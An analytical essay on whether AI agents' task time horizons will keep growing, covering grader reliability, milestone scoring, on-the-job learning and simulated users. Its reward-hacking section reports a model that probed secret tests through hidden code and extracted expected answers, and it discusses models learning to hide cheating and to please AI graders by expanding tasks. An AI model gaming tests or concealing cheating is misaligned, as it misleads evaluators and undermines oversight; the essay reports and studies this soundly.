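The calculation so far assumes that the score is right, but a large program's score is often wrong because the tests cover only some of what the program should do. They may check that an online shop accepts an order but not what happens when two customers buy the last item at the same moment. They are also a poor measure of whether another engineer could maintain the code.

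The gap between passing tests and being good enough to accept is already wide for small code changes. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, agents fix real issues from open-source projects and are scored with the projects' own tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 fixes written by agents as if deciding whether to accept them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, which METR used to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

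Some of the rejected fixes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often, with 61 and 63 fixes, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. Automatic grading can therefore miss differences between models that matter to the people who will use the code.

The study doesn't show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no chance to revise it after a review, as human contributors usually do. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The original human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results can't show how the gap depends on length.

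For judging whether growth will slow, the trend in the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance matters more than the gap's size. Maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. This is weak evidence that test scores are rising faster than real quality. However, the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't score.

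Expert review is also imperfect. When the maintainers reviewed human fixes that their own projects had already accepted, they approved only 68% of them. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of good work and 20% of bad work, and half the work is good. One review then gives about 0.18 bits of information about whether the work is good, instead of the 1 bit a perfect review would give, so training needs between five and six times as many reviews. Lee similarly notes that people in ordinary workplaces might not agree on whether a finished task was done well.

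Random disagreement between reviewers makes training more expensive, but it averages out over enough reviews. A consistent bias doesn't average out. If reviewers always prefer confident writing, more reviews will only train the model to write more confidently. The strength of the objection that a grader is unreliable therefore depends on whether its errors are random or whether a model could learn to trigger them.

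Even when a result is easy to measure, training on it can reward luck. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, which anyone can time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that careful checking showed the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to be random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. RL based on the unchecked times would have reinforced whatever the two older models had done in their lucky runs.

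A research plan is even harder to check. If it takes six months to find out whether the plan was good, developers will probably have replaced the model that wrote it by then. They could have experts judge the plans immediately, but at an illustrative $100 an hour, four hours of review for each of 100,000 rollouts would cost $40 million and take 200 person-years. Large developers could afford that, but they would have only the experts' opinions and still wouldn't know which plans would have worked.

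### Credit for part of the work

The simplest way to get more from a long rollout is to score intermediate goals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, did this for 46 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific computing and games. The grader checks several parts of each task and combines them into one score:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K·r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

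Here r is the score for one part, between 0 and 1, and w is its weight. Some parts are pass-or-fail, such as whether a service responds. Others score higher the closer the agent comes to reproducing a result, such as a published measurement.

The researchers ran 17 models with a limit of 90 minutes per task and counted a task as solved if R reached 0.95. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks, and the models averaged 6.4%. When the researchers required a perfect score, ten of the 17 models solved no tasks.

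Partial credit revealed much more variation than pass-or-fail scoring. Of the 782 runs, 50 solved the task, 241 made almost no progress, and the other 491 fell somewhere in between. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but scored 0.94 on one, which pass-or-fail scoring would treat the same as a run that made almost no progress. At a 6.4% success rate, a pass-or-fail score carries 0.34 bits of information per run. Sorting the same runs into solved, partly done and hardly started raises this to 1.2 bits, and the exact scores carry more. Some of that information is about which tasks are easy, so the gain for training would be smaller.

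The low success rates are poor evidence of a barrier to long tasks. The benchmark's developers adjusted its tasks until they were hard for one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro. About four in five of the failed runs also hit the time limit while the agent was still working. Those runs weren't close to success, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model, but the benchmark partly measures speed. It shows that milestones can give useful feedback on tasks where agents nearly always fail, which contradicts the argument about weak feedback.

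Milestones have their own limits. Li and colleagues computed the scores only after each run had ended, so the scores show how far an agent got but not which decision stopped it. If a project has ten equally weighted parts and the last is making the others work together, an agent can score 0.9 for a system that doesn't run. Developers can give the last part more weight, but then they lose some of the extra feedback that milestones provide. Someone also has to know the milestones in advance, which is possible when reproducing a known result but much harder for a project whose plan should change as the work goes on.

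### Rubrics, model graders and predictions

Written rubrics allow partial credit for work that no program can test. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item, then a person or another model awards the points. Rubrics fail when the most important quality isn't on the list. A rubric for research plans might reward a clear hypothesis, a control group and a large enough sample. A model can learn to include all three every time and still propose experiments that aren't worth running.

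A language model can grade outputs cheaply enough for developers to collect millions of scores. But the grader is a fixed target, and the model in training can discover its faults. In a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi says the model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants, and that it often expands a task beyond the request. He inferred this from the model's behaviour, without access to its training. One would expect such behaviour if training had rewarded thoroughness whether or not the user had asked for it.

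Learned predictors address a different weakness, which is that many actions share one score. Developers train a model to estimate the final score from an unfinished rollout. If the estimate falls from 60% to 35% after an agent chooses a database, training can discourage that choice specifically, without waiting for the rollout to end or penalizing the hundreds of actions around it. Game-playing programs use the same idea to evaluate a move before the game is over.

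Such a predictor must learn from finished rollouts, which are scarce for the long tasks where it would help most. Developers could train it on shorter projects and hope that the same warning signs apply to longer ones. It may also learn signs that accompany success without causing it, such as detailed progress notes, and an agent trained on its predictions would then write more notes. Developers can catch this by still scoring some finished rollouts and checking whether those with high predictions still score well.

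Experts can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. This avoids the problem that one reviewer's 7 out of 10 is another's 5, and developers can train a grading model on the choices so that experts don't have to judge every rollout. If an expert needs four hours to read each output, 10,000 comparisons would take 80,000 hours and cost $8 million at $100 an hour. But a comparison shows only which output looks better to the expert now. If both outputs are plans that would fail for a reason that appears in month five, the expert's choice doesn't help the model avoid it.

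### Reward hacking in long tasks

A worse problem arises when models look for flaws in the grader. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require. METR (2026) found so much of it when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 in June that it could not settle on a time horizon for the model. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

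The 50% horizon then depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster could therefore use the same test to predict either a plateau or very rapid growth.

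None of the three figures is a sound estimate, and METR doesn't present them as such. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures the model's skill at breaking the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the 270-hour figure implausible.

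Cheating matters even more in training, because RL reinforces whatever scored well. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in the grader in 2% of its rollouts. On a short task that it solves honestly half the time, about 4% of the rewarded rollouts come from cheating. On a long task that it solves honestly 2% of the time, half of them do. Cheating can take the same few steps however long the task is, while honest success gets rarer as tasks get longer. A developer who moves to longer tasks too quickly would therefore teach the model to cheat, even as its scores rose.

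Penalising the cheating that developers detect may also train models to hide it. METR saw the frequent, open cheating as a partly reassuring sign that OpenAI could catch bad behaviour. It warned that if a later model showed much less cheating, the model might have learned to avoid detection. If a model's time horizon jumps while its detected cheating falls, METR will have to work out whether the model became more capable and honest or just better at hiding its cheating.

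### Whether checking stays easier than doing

The strongest counterargument is that checking work is usually easier than doing it. A reader can follow a proof that took a mathematician months to find. A grader can also have resources the agent lacks, such as a reference solution, hidden tests, more computing time or the records of a finished project. As models improve, they get better at grading work as well as doing it, so the quality of feedback might keep pace with the length of tasks.

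Some evidence for this comes from software. In the study of failed runs by teams of agents discussed earlier, the researchers judged that an independent reviewer could have caught the main error in 74% of the runs. One user whom Zvi quotes considers GPT-6.2 Astra an excellent code reviewer but does not plan to let it build or design anything. This is only one opinion, but it fits the claim that a model can check work it would not do well itself.

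A second model can make checking easier by searching for faults. If it reports that a program crashes on a certain input, the grader can run the program and find out within seconds. The grader then only has to check a series of small claims instead of judging the whole program. This works less well for a research plan, because confirming a criticism such as "the plan will produce nothing of interest" takes as long as carrying out the plan.

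Agents are also poor at judging when their work is complete. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which an agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75, apparently believing it had finished. Seven different models did this on the same legal task, with about 20 minutes left. Because they all made the same mistake, another model of the same kind might have approved the work too. In METR's judgment tasks, described earlier, models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

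Longer tasks may require more accurate graders, so graders could improve and still not be good enough. Imagine a grader that accepts all good work and catches 95% of bad work. When agents succeed half the time, 95% of the work it accepts is good. When they succeed 5% of the time, only 51% is. To get back to 95%, the grader would have to catch 99.7% of the bad work. Developers can keep success rates higher by lengthening tasks gradually, as long as they can make tasks of every length in between. They can do that for well-specified software, where tests, milestones and fault-finding models also work best. For such projects, weak feedback is more likely to raise the cost of training than to stop time horizons from growing.

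For work that depends on judgment, models may have to rely on skills they learn from other tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account, it remains unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work whose success is harder to measure. Measurements of AI progress have so far mostly avoided such work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind its Anthropic estimate covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement.

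### Measuring progress where feedback is slow

Some early results on research judgment look encouraging. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on TasteVal, a benchmark of "research taste" in designing experiments, scoring above the previous trend. Zvi reports doubts about the benchmark, including that the model may have seen some answers beforehand. A test with prepared answers also gives quick feedback, so training on similar questions might not teach a model to choose research that proves valuable a year later.

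A better test would measure outcomes. Researchers could ask an older and a newer model to propose experiments, mix the proposals together, and have people carry them out without knowing which model wrote which. If 10% of the older model's proposals and 20% of the newer one's led to something useful, about 100 proposals from each would put the difference at two standard errors. If each experiment took one person a week, the test would take about four person-years, which a large developer could easily afford. Repeating it with each new generation of models would produce a trend line for judgment, which doesn't exist yet.

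METR could also repeat its study of maintainers using current models and code changes that take people a week or more, and let the agents respond to the maintainers' comments. If the maintainers' acceptance rate rose as quickly as test scores, tests would be a good enough guide for training on projects of that length. If test scores kept rising while acceptance stalled, horizons based on automatic grading would overstate progress on real software.

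The most direct test would be for a developer to give one copy of a model much more RL on checkable tasks, leave another copy unchanged, and have experts compare their research plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If the extra training made the plans clearly better, slow feedback would matter little, because models could learn judgment from work that is quick to score. If it made no difference, agents would have to learn each kind of judgment from its own results, and their horizons in those fields could grow only as fast as the results came in.

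## Judging whether agents must learn on the job

No training set can prepare an agent for everything in a month-long project, such as one customer's preferences or the quirks of one company's software. A person learns these things during the work. Today's agents have trouble doing so because using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. If long projects require learning on the job, growth in time horizons should slow once tasks are long enough for a person to get much better at the work along the way while an agent improves little.

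### Patel's argument

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) came to this argument after spending over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his show. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, even though each is short and involves only text. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what the audience responded to and what he liked, but he had no comparable way to teach a model.

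Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. He did see models improve within a session. After he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

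In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected developers to release partial versions of this ability in 2026 and to need perhaps another five to ten years to reach the human level. He also noted that developers were paying to train models in particular programs such as Excel, which they would have little reason to do if models could soon learn on the job. Developers' spending on simulated workplaces and company archives in 2026 fits this reading, but Patel himself considers another explanation, which is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

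Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but replied that most useful tasks have a different bottleneck. Software agents in mid-2025 fell short of what people could do in three hours, which he blamed on poor agency and general confusion rather than a lack of experience. He also thought RL could resemble human learning, since people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. He thought AI systems were worse than people at reliably judging their own work and at learning much from a few examples, but were improving at both.

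Patel's examples are short tasks, so they don't directly concern time horizons. He compares a model with an editor who has worked for him for months, whereas METR compares agents with people new to the project. On METR's measure, on-the-job learning matters only when a task is long enough for the newcomer to learn during it.

A rough calculation shows how much learning on the job could matter. Suppose a person finishes a project in 167 hours and works five times as fast after the first 40. Without that improvement, the project would take about 675 hours. An agent that stayed a newcomer would therefore need a horizon four times as long, or two extra doublings, which take eight months at a four-month doubling time. If the person became 18 times as fast, the top of the range METR found when it compared contractors with maintainers, the agent would need 3.8 extra doublings. Few people improve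 that much in a week, so these figures favor Patel's argument. They imply a delay, after which growth would resume. Horizons would hit a ceiling only if later parts of the project needed a skill that a newcomer lacks, however much time they have.

### Facts, the state of the work and skill

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes between the length of a task, the size of a model's context window, and whether information lasts between sessions. A large window doesn't give an agent lasting memory, and an agent can finish a long task with a small window if its harness keeps good records.

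The things an agent must retain through a long project also vary. An agent building a payroll system must remember facts, such as that the client pays some staff on the 15th. It needs an accurate record of the state of the work, such as which of twelve data files it has converted. It may also need a skill, such as working out from a vague complaint which part of this client's software is at fault.

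Notes can supply the facts, provided the agent writes them down and finds them again. They can also record the state of the work, but that changes with every action, so an entry may be out of date within days. Notes help with a skill only as far as someone can put it into words. A note can include "check the time zone first", but it can't convey most of an editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long.

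### How the present substitutes lose information

Suppose that on day two the payroll agent tries a faster calculation library, finds that it rounds some payments wrongly and goes back to the slow one. On day nine it has to speed up the program. Each of the usual substitutes for on-the-job learning can fail at this point:

| Substitute | How it works | How the agent loses the discovery | How a false entry survives |
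|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | The model sees the whole history at once | It overlooks one remark among hundreds of pages | An early mistake stays in view beside its correction |
| Summarising | When the window fills, the model writes a summary and continues from that | The summary mentions the slow library but not the reason for it | Later summaries copy the mistake after the evidence has gone |
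| Note files | The agent writes notes and reads them in later sessions | It didn't think the discovery worth noting | Nobody deletes a note that is out of date |
| Retrieval | The harness searches stored records and shows the model the best matches | A search for "speed" misses a record about rounding | An outdated record matches better than its correction |
| Separate agents for subtasks | A coordinating agent briefs a fresh agent for each piece | The brief leaves the discovery out | The coordinator believes a false report that a piece is finished |
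| Periodic retraining | The developer trains the next model partly on records of past work | The project ends first, or one client's problem barely affects training | The new model learns a mistake in the records |

Patel ran into the summarising problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It often reversed an optimisation that had taken them a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), retrieval gets worse as a project goes on because outdated and low-quality entries pile up. Memory systems therefore need a way to remove entries as well as add them.

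Longer windows avoid these losses, but a model may use a full window badly. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how performance can drop sharply once the history fills more than a critical share of the window, a problem known as context rot. How much this matters depends on the task. In the addition experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a long history alone did little harm to very large models, but the models had to find only the latest total and a number on a short list, which is much easier than finding one remark from day two.

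Retraining is slow and produces one model for all users. Providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* says that monthly releases trained on successful coding sessions might produce very powerful coding agents, but that this would not be continual learning.

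### Fitting 20 million tokens into a window of one million

Suppose a project produces 20 million tokens of history and the model's context window holds one million. The harness would have to compress the history twentyfold to fit it in the window, or fortyfold if half the window must stay free for current work.

Summarising in stages makes the loss worse. If the harness shrinks each full window to a 50,000-token summary, it does so 20 times before the project ends, and a detail from the first day is lost if any summary omits it. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the detail, the chance that it lasts to the end is 36%. At 99%, it is 82%. The harness can avoid this loss by keeping the full history on disk, where 20 million tokens take up less than 100 megabytes, but the agent then has to realise when to look something up.

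An agent can safely drop from its context window anything it can easily get back, such as file contents, documentation and the output of tests it can rerun. If this material makes up 18 million of the 20 million tokens, the remaining two million need only two- to fourfold compression. Dropping the reasons for decisions, the approaches that failed or the user's instructions is risky, and losing observations of something that no longer exists is worse. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent had to repair a spreadsheet and document the errors as they looked before the repair. It changed the spreadsheet before it had finished documenting them, and no later search could have recovered the missing evidence.

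*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay in favour of notes, gives a hypothetical example of much stronger compression, in which a 500,000-token task leaves about 1,000 tokens of memories. At that rate, the 20 million tokens would shrink to 40,000 and fit easily. But at the end of each task, the agent would have to guess which 1,000 tokens later tasks will need.

### Keeping an audited record of the work

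LongHorizon-Harness, the system built by Ma and colleagues, keeps the state of the work outside the working agent's context. It repeats a cycle of up to 25 rounds:

1. A manager, which has no access to the computer, reads the record of requirements, files and known facts, and defines one subtask.
2. A fresh agent carries out the subtask within 30 minutes and reports what it did.
3. An auditor, which can inspect the computer but not change anything, checks the result for itself.
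4. The manager updates the record from the auditor's findings and discards the working agent's history.

The researchers ran the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, with and without this system. With it, the model's success rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, as they did in OpenAI's March data, the gain on WeaveBench is equivalent to about two doublings of task length, and the gain on Terminal-Bench to about half a doubling.

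In one WeaveBench task, the ordinary agent noticed that a window had stopped responding but kept going back to it for more than 400 steps. The new system recorded the failed attempt, and later agents worked on the evidence still missing.

On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 desktop tasks, completion rose from 2.8% to 8.3% with Qwen, and from 7 to 12 tasks out of 34 with Claude Opus 4.7. These gains are harder to interpret because the comparison runs took one action at a time, whereas the new system could switch between the screen and the command line. Extra computation may also explain part of the WeaveBench result, because the system used 2.3 times as many tokens there. On Terminal-Bench, however, it used 24% fewer tokens. On 17 game tasks, it cut Opus's average from 16.5 million tokens to 11.1 million but raised Qwen's from 10.7 million to 34.3 million. Ma and colleagues think Qwen, the weaker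 model, needed more rounds of repair.

Better software can therefore do much to keep the record accurate, at least on tasks of an hour or two (the median OSWorld task takes a person about 1.6 hours). It does less to improve skill. Gains were smaller on several kinds of short analytical task, and performance sometimes fell. Ma and colleagues write that auditing can detect a wrong result but can't give a model an ability it lacks.

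### Measuring whether experience helps

An agent learns on the job if it does better on later parts of a project because it has worked on the earlier parts. To test for this, researchers have to compare the experienced agent with a fresh copy that starts at the same point in the project. A rising success rate isn't enough evidence, since the later parts may be easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made this comparison in six fields. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with misleading table names, using as few queries as it can, and halfway through the names and formats change. For each system, the researchers calculated:

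gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A gain of 100% would mean that experience brought the agent to a perfect score. The best system reached 25.4%:

| What the agent carries forward | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history, in the window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notes that it keeps updating | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
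| Stored memories, ten retrieved at a time | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. It did in two of the three comparisons with notes, but retrieval did as well as the full history at the same cost, about $18 a run. The most expensive system, which maintained a playbook of lessons, cost $63 a run and gained only 8.6%. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after being told that their answers were wrong. They learned most in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals, and very little in adapting to a codebase, which is closest to METR's tasks. The 25.4% figure doesn't show how far agents fall short of an employee, because there is no matching figure for people.

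*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with code. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, series of related tasks in four settings and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. When its context window included records of earlier attempts, its average success rate rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. On issues from a single code repository, the rate rose from 13% to as much as 39%. Feedback is one likely reason for the difference. The model made 16 attempts at a time, and a grader scored them all, so the researchers could keep the best one. An employee usually gets one attempt and often no score.

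This experiment also shows that it is hard to predict what a harness should keep. Keeping only successful attempts worked better for file-management tasks (78%, against 63% to 67% when the record included failures), but including failures worked slightly better for the code repository.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses more realistic work. It has 120 professional assignments with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the assignments. These scores don't necessarily mean the agent learned poorly, because a constant 75% chance of passing each level would give nearly the same numbers, 46% and 24%. The later levels are also harder by design, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether experience helped.

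Researchers could use the benchmark to answer the question, because they can start an agent at any level with the earlier files prepared. They could let one copy of an agent work through the first four levels, then correct its files themselves and compare its performance on the fifth level with that of a fresh copy given the same files. With 120 assignments, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65% would be more than twice its standard error. Having some professionals do the same assignments from the beginning and others start at level five would show how much experience helps a person.

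### Updating weights during use

Changing an agent's weights could in principle give it skills that can't be written down in notes. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried this with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. GRPO alone raised the success rate from 28.8% to 37.0%, while keeping records in the context window alone raised it to 49.4%. Using both raised it to 51.6%, but the 2.2-point gain over records alone is small enough to be chance.

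Agents with records in their context window increasingly submitted database answers without running a query first. When their weights were also updated, they went back to running queries first. Another update method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the feedback, lowered average success slightly when used alone.

Updating weights can also erase earlier learning, but notes and prompts have a similar problem. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained a small model on tool use, then finance, then biology. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved its finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. One weight-update method ended at or above its starting level in all three fields because it trained each new version to stay close to the previous one. This also made it slow to replace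 facts that had changed. RL handled changed facts best but was sensitive to noisy scores, which are common in long projects.

Newer methods are meant to limit the damage. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose where in its weights to store new knowledge so that it forgets less. Developers also have a security reason to be careful about updating a shared model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that bad actors could easily teach a model racism if every user's feedback changed it. Mirtaheri and colleagues avoided changing the shared model by training a small set of extra weights for each setting. A company could do the same for each long project, but it would need enough scored attempts to train on.

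### Whether context and new releases are enough

Every model on METR's chart had fixed weights while METR tested it. Agents went from tasks of seconds to tasks of a day or more without on-the-job learning of the kind Patel describes, as each release brought better general skills. Anyone who expects the lack of such learning to slow growth has to explain why it matters more for month-long tasks than for day-long ones.

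A context window of one million tokens could also hold 33 days of notes, at 30,000 tokens of useful notes a day. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, notes provide information, but real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. A year-long project would probably get several new models, each of which could read the notes from earlier ones. A month-long project might end before the next release, so its agent would have only the skills it had at the start.

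This combination leaves out skill that is specific to the project and hard to put into words. Patel expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, which he calls very text-based. If he is right, growth in time horizons should slow little on METR's chart and more in work such as editing, where quality depends on one person's taste.

The dates make the disagreement testable. At a doubling time of four months, the 16-hour horizon of early 2026 reaches a working month around mid-2027. Patel's forecasts put human-level learning on the job between 2030 and 2035. A member of the *AI 2027* team, replying to his first essay, gave it even odds of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the discovery. All these dates are well after mid-2027. If a month of software work requires such learning, growth should slow noticeably during 2027,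 and experienced agents should do hardly better than fresh copies in the later weeks of a project. Until such signs appear, it is reasonable to allow for a delay of up to two doublings for well-documented software work, and a longer one for jobs that people learn mainly by doing.

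## Allowing for other people, new information and real events

A long project depends on things that nobody knows when it begins. Over several weeks, a client may change the requirements, a supplier may deliver late, an experiment may give a surprising result, or a colleague may need persuading before the work can go on. Sometimes, as Lee notes, people aren't sure what task needs doing. A one-hour bug fix involves few of these problems. If agents handle them badly, growth in their time horizons should slow once most tasks of a given length depend on other people or outside events. It should slow least in work that one person could do alone at a computer.

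### How much help a month-long horizon allows

METR's time horizons don't cover such work. One of the original authors acknowledges in a January 2026 note for METR that the time horizons leave open how much feedback from a manager a very long project allows.

The definition can decide whether an agent passes or fails. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate. It has a 6% chance of finishing a four-week project alone. Now suppose a manager checks the work every Friday, catches every fatal mistake and has the agent redo any week that went wrong. If the attempts are independent, the agent will almost certainly finish, after an average of eight weeks' work.

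People who work with agents seem to want the second arrangement. For *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) collected over 115 hours of screen recordings of 50 professionals from 40 occupations using agents on long problems. The professionals cared more about continuing interaction, such as revising plans, than about whether the agent could finish in one attempt. OpenAI's staff likewise remained central to the research that its agents helped with. Forecasts of how useful agents will be to such people should therefore allow for feedback, but forecasts of agents replacing them should not.

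The time people spend giving agents feedback may not fall as fast as horizons grow. The METR author warns that an agent needing help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take a person longer.

### What messiness does to success and to the trend

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of some of the missing features. They scored each of their tasks that lasted at least a minute by counting how many of 16 features it had, including a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, no way to check the answer and a need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

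Agents did worse on messier tasks, but improved on them at about the same rate as on tidier ones. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

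This penalty has about the same effect as making a task one and a half times as long, which lowers success from 50% to 42% on a logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Two points of messiness are therefore equivalent to roughly one doubling of task length. A research paper, at 6 to 12 points above the average task, would require three to six extra doublings of the horizon, or one to two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

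That would delay growth, which would then continue at the old rate. Growth would slow only if messiness increased more steeply with task length in real work than in METR's tasks. If every doubling of length brought an extra half point of messiness, the horizon on real work would double about every five months instead of every four.

These figures are rough because they extend the penalty to tasks far messier than any that Kwa and colleagues tested, none of which involved other people. The researchers also chose features that they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so newer models may be less affected. What confuses a person also may not confuse an agent. When the researchers gave the files in one task meaningless names and described the target more vaguely, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original request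 had contained a misleading search term.

### Information that only people have

When the best agents had a horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI published an essay on why most hour-long work remained unautomated. Among the reasons it gave was METR's focus on software. A similar chart based on chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Another reason was that many jobs demand high reliability, and at 99% success METR's curve put the horizon below one minute.

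The third reason was missing context, which Epoch AI illustrates with emails. A model could write a polite reply about a possible job, but it didn't know whether the person it was replying for wanted the job or when they were free to talk. It also couldn't follow up on a conversation it had no record of. Access to a calendar solves part of this. Recording every conversation would solve more, but it would raise security and privacy problems, and people would have to accept being recorded.

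Missing context might slow the growth of the time horizon, whereas neither the focus on software nor the demand for reliability implies a slowdown. On a longer project, an agent will more often need something that only a colleague knows. The early agents that Kwa and colleagues studied were bad at noticing when they lacked information. In one task, they guessed how to use a program and read its documentation only after an error.

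Newer agents are much better at finding what colleagues have written down. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a workspace of 15 project channels with about 3,000 messages, linked to code and documents. People and agents produced the messages while doing research projects, and people wrote or substantially rewrote about 70% of them. Many of the benchmark's 140 questions require an agent to reconcile outdated or conflicting statements. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 80.25%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 60.48%. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42% and Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, scored 73%.

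The largest part of that gain came on questions that had no answer or rested on a false premise, where the score rose from 21% to 75%. In a quarter of these cases, Astra still began by answering as though the premise were true. An agent has to recognise that the record lacks an answer before it can decide to ask someone, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it then asks the right colleague or gets a reply.

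### Training with people who cannot start again

Other people also make training harder. RL compares several attempts at the same task. A developer can reset a program between attempts, but a supplier who has negotiated with the agent remembers its first offer. A market also changes between attempts, partly because of the agent's own trades. If each negotiation lasts a month, a hundred rounds of training take more than eight years, no matter how many negotiations run in parallel or how quickly the agent replies.

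Developers can avoid the wait by having language models play the other people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well this works in customer service. They had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same roles to 31 language models. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. At that maximum, the odds of success were twice as high as with people, which is about the effect of halving a task's length in OpenAI's March data.

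The simulated customers were too helpful. One might give a full name, email address and order number in the first message, while a real customer would write only that they needed help with a return. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers rewrote one model's instructions to correct these faults, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

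*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries on the retail tasks. An agent's success varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from simulated scores can't correct the error.

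Such errors could affect what an agent learns in training. An agent that practises on customers who volunteer everything may not learn to ask questions. The automatic score may also reward the wrong behaviour. Of the conversations with people that it marked as failures, the customers considered 70.6% successful, though they may have overlooked breaches of company policy.

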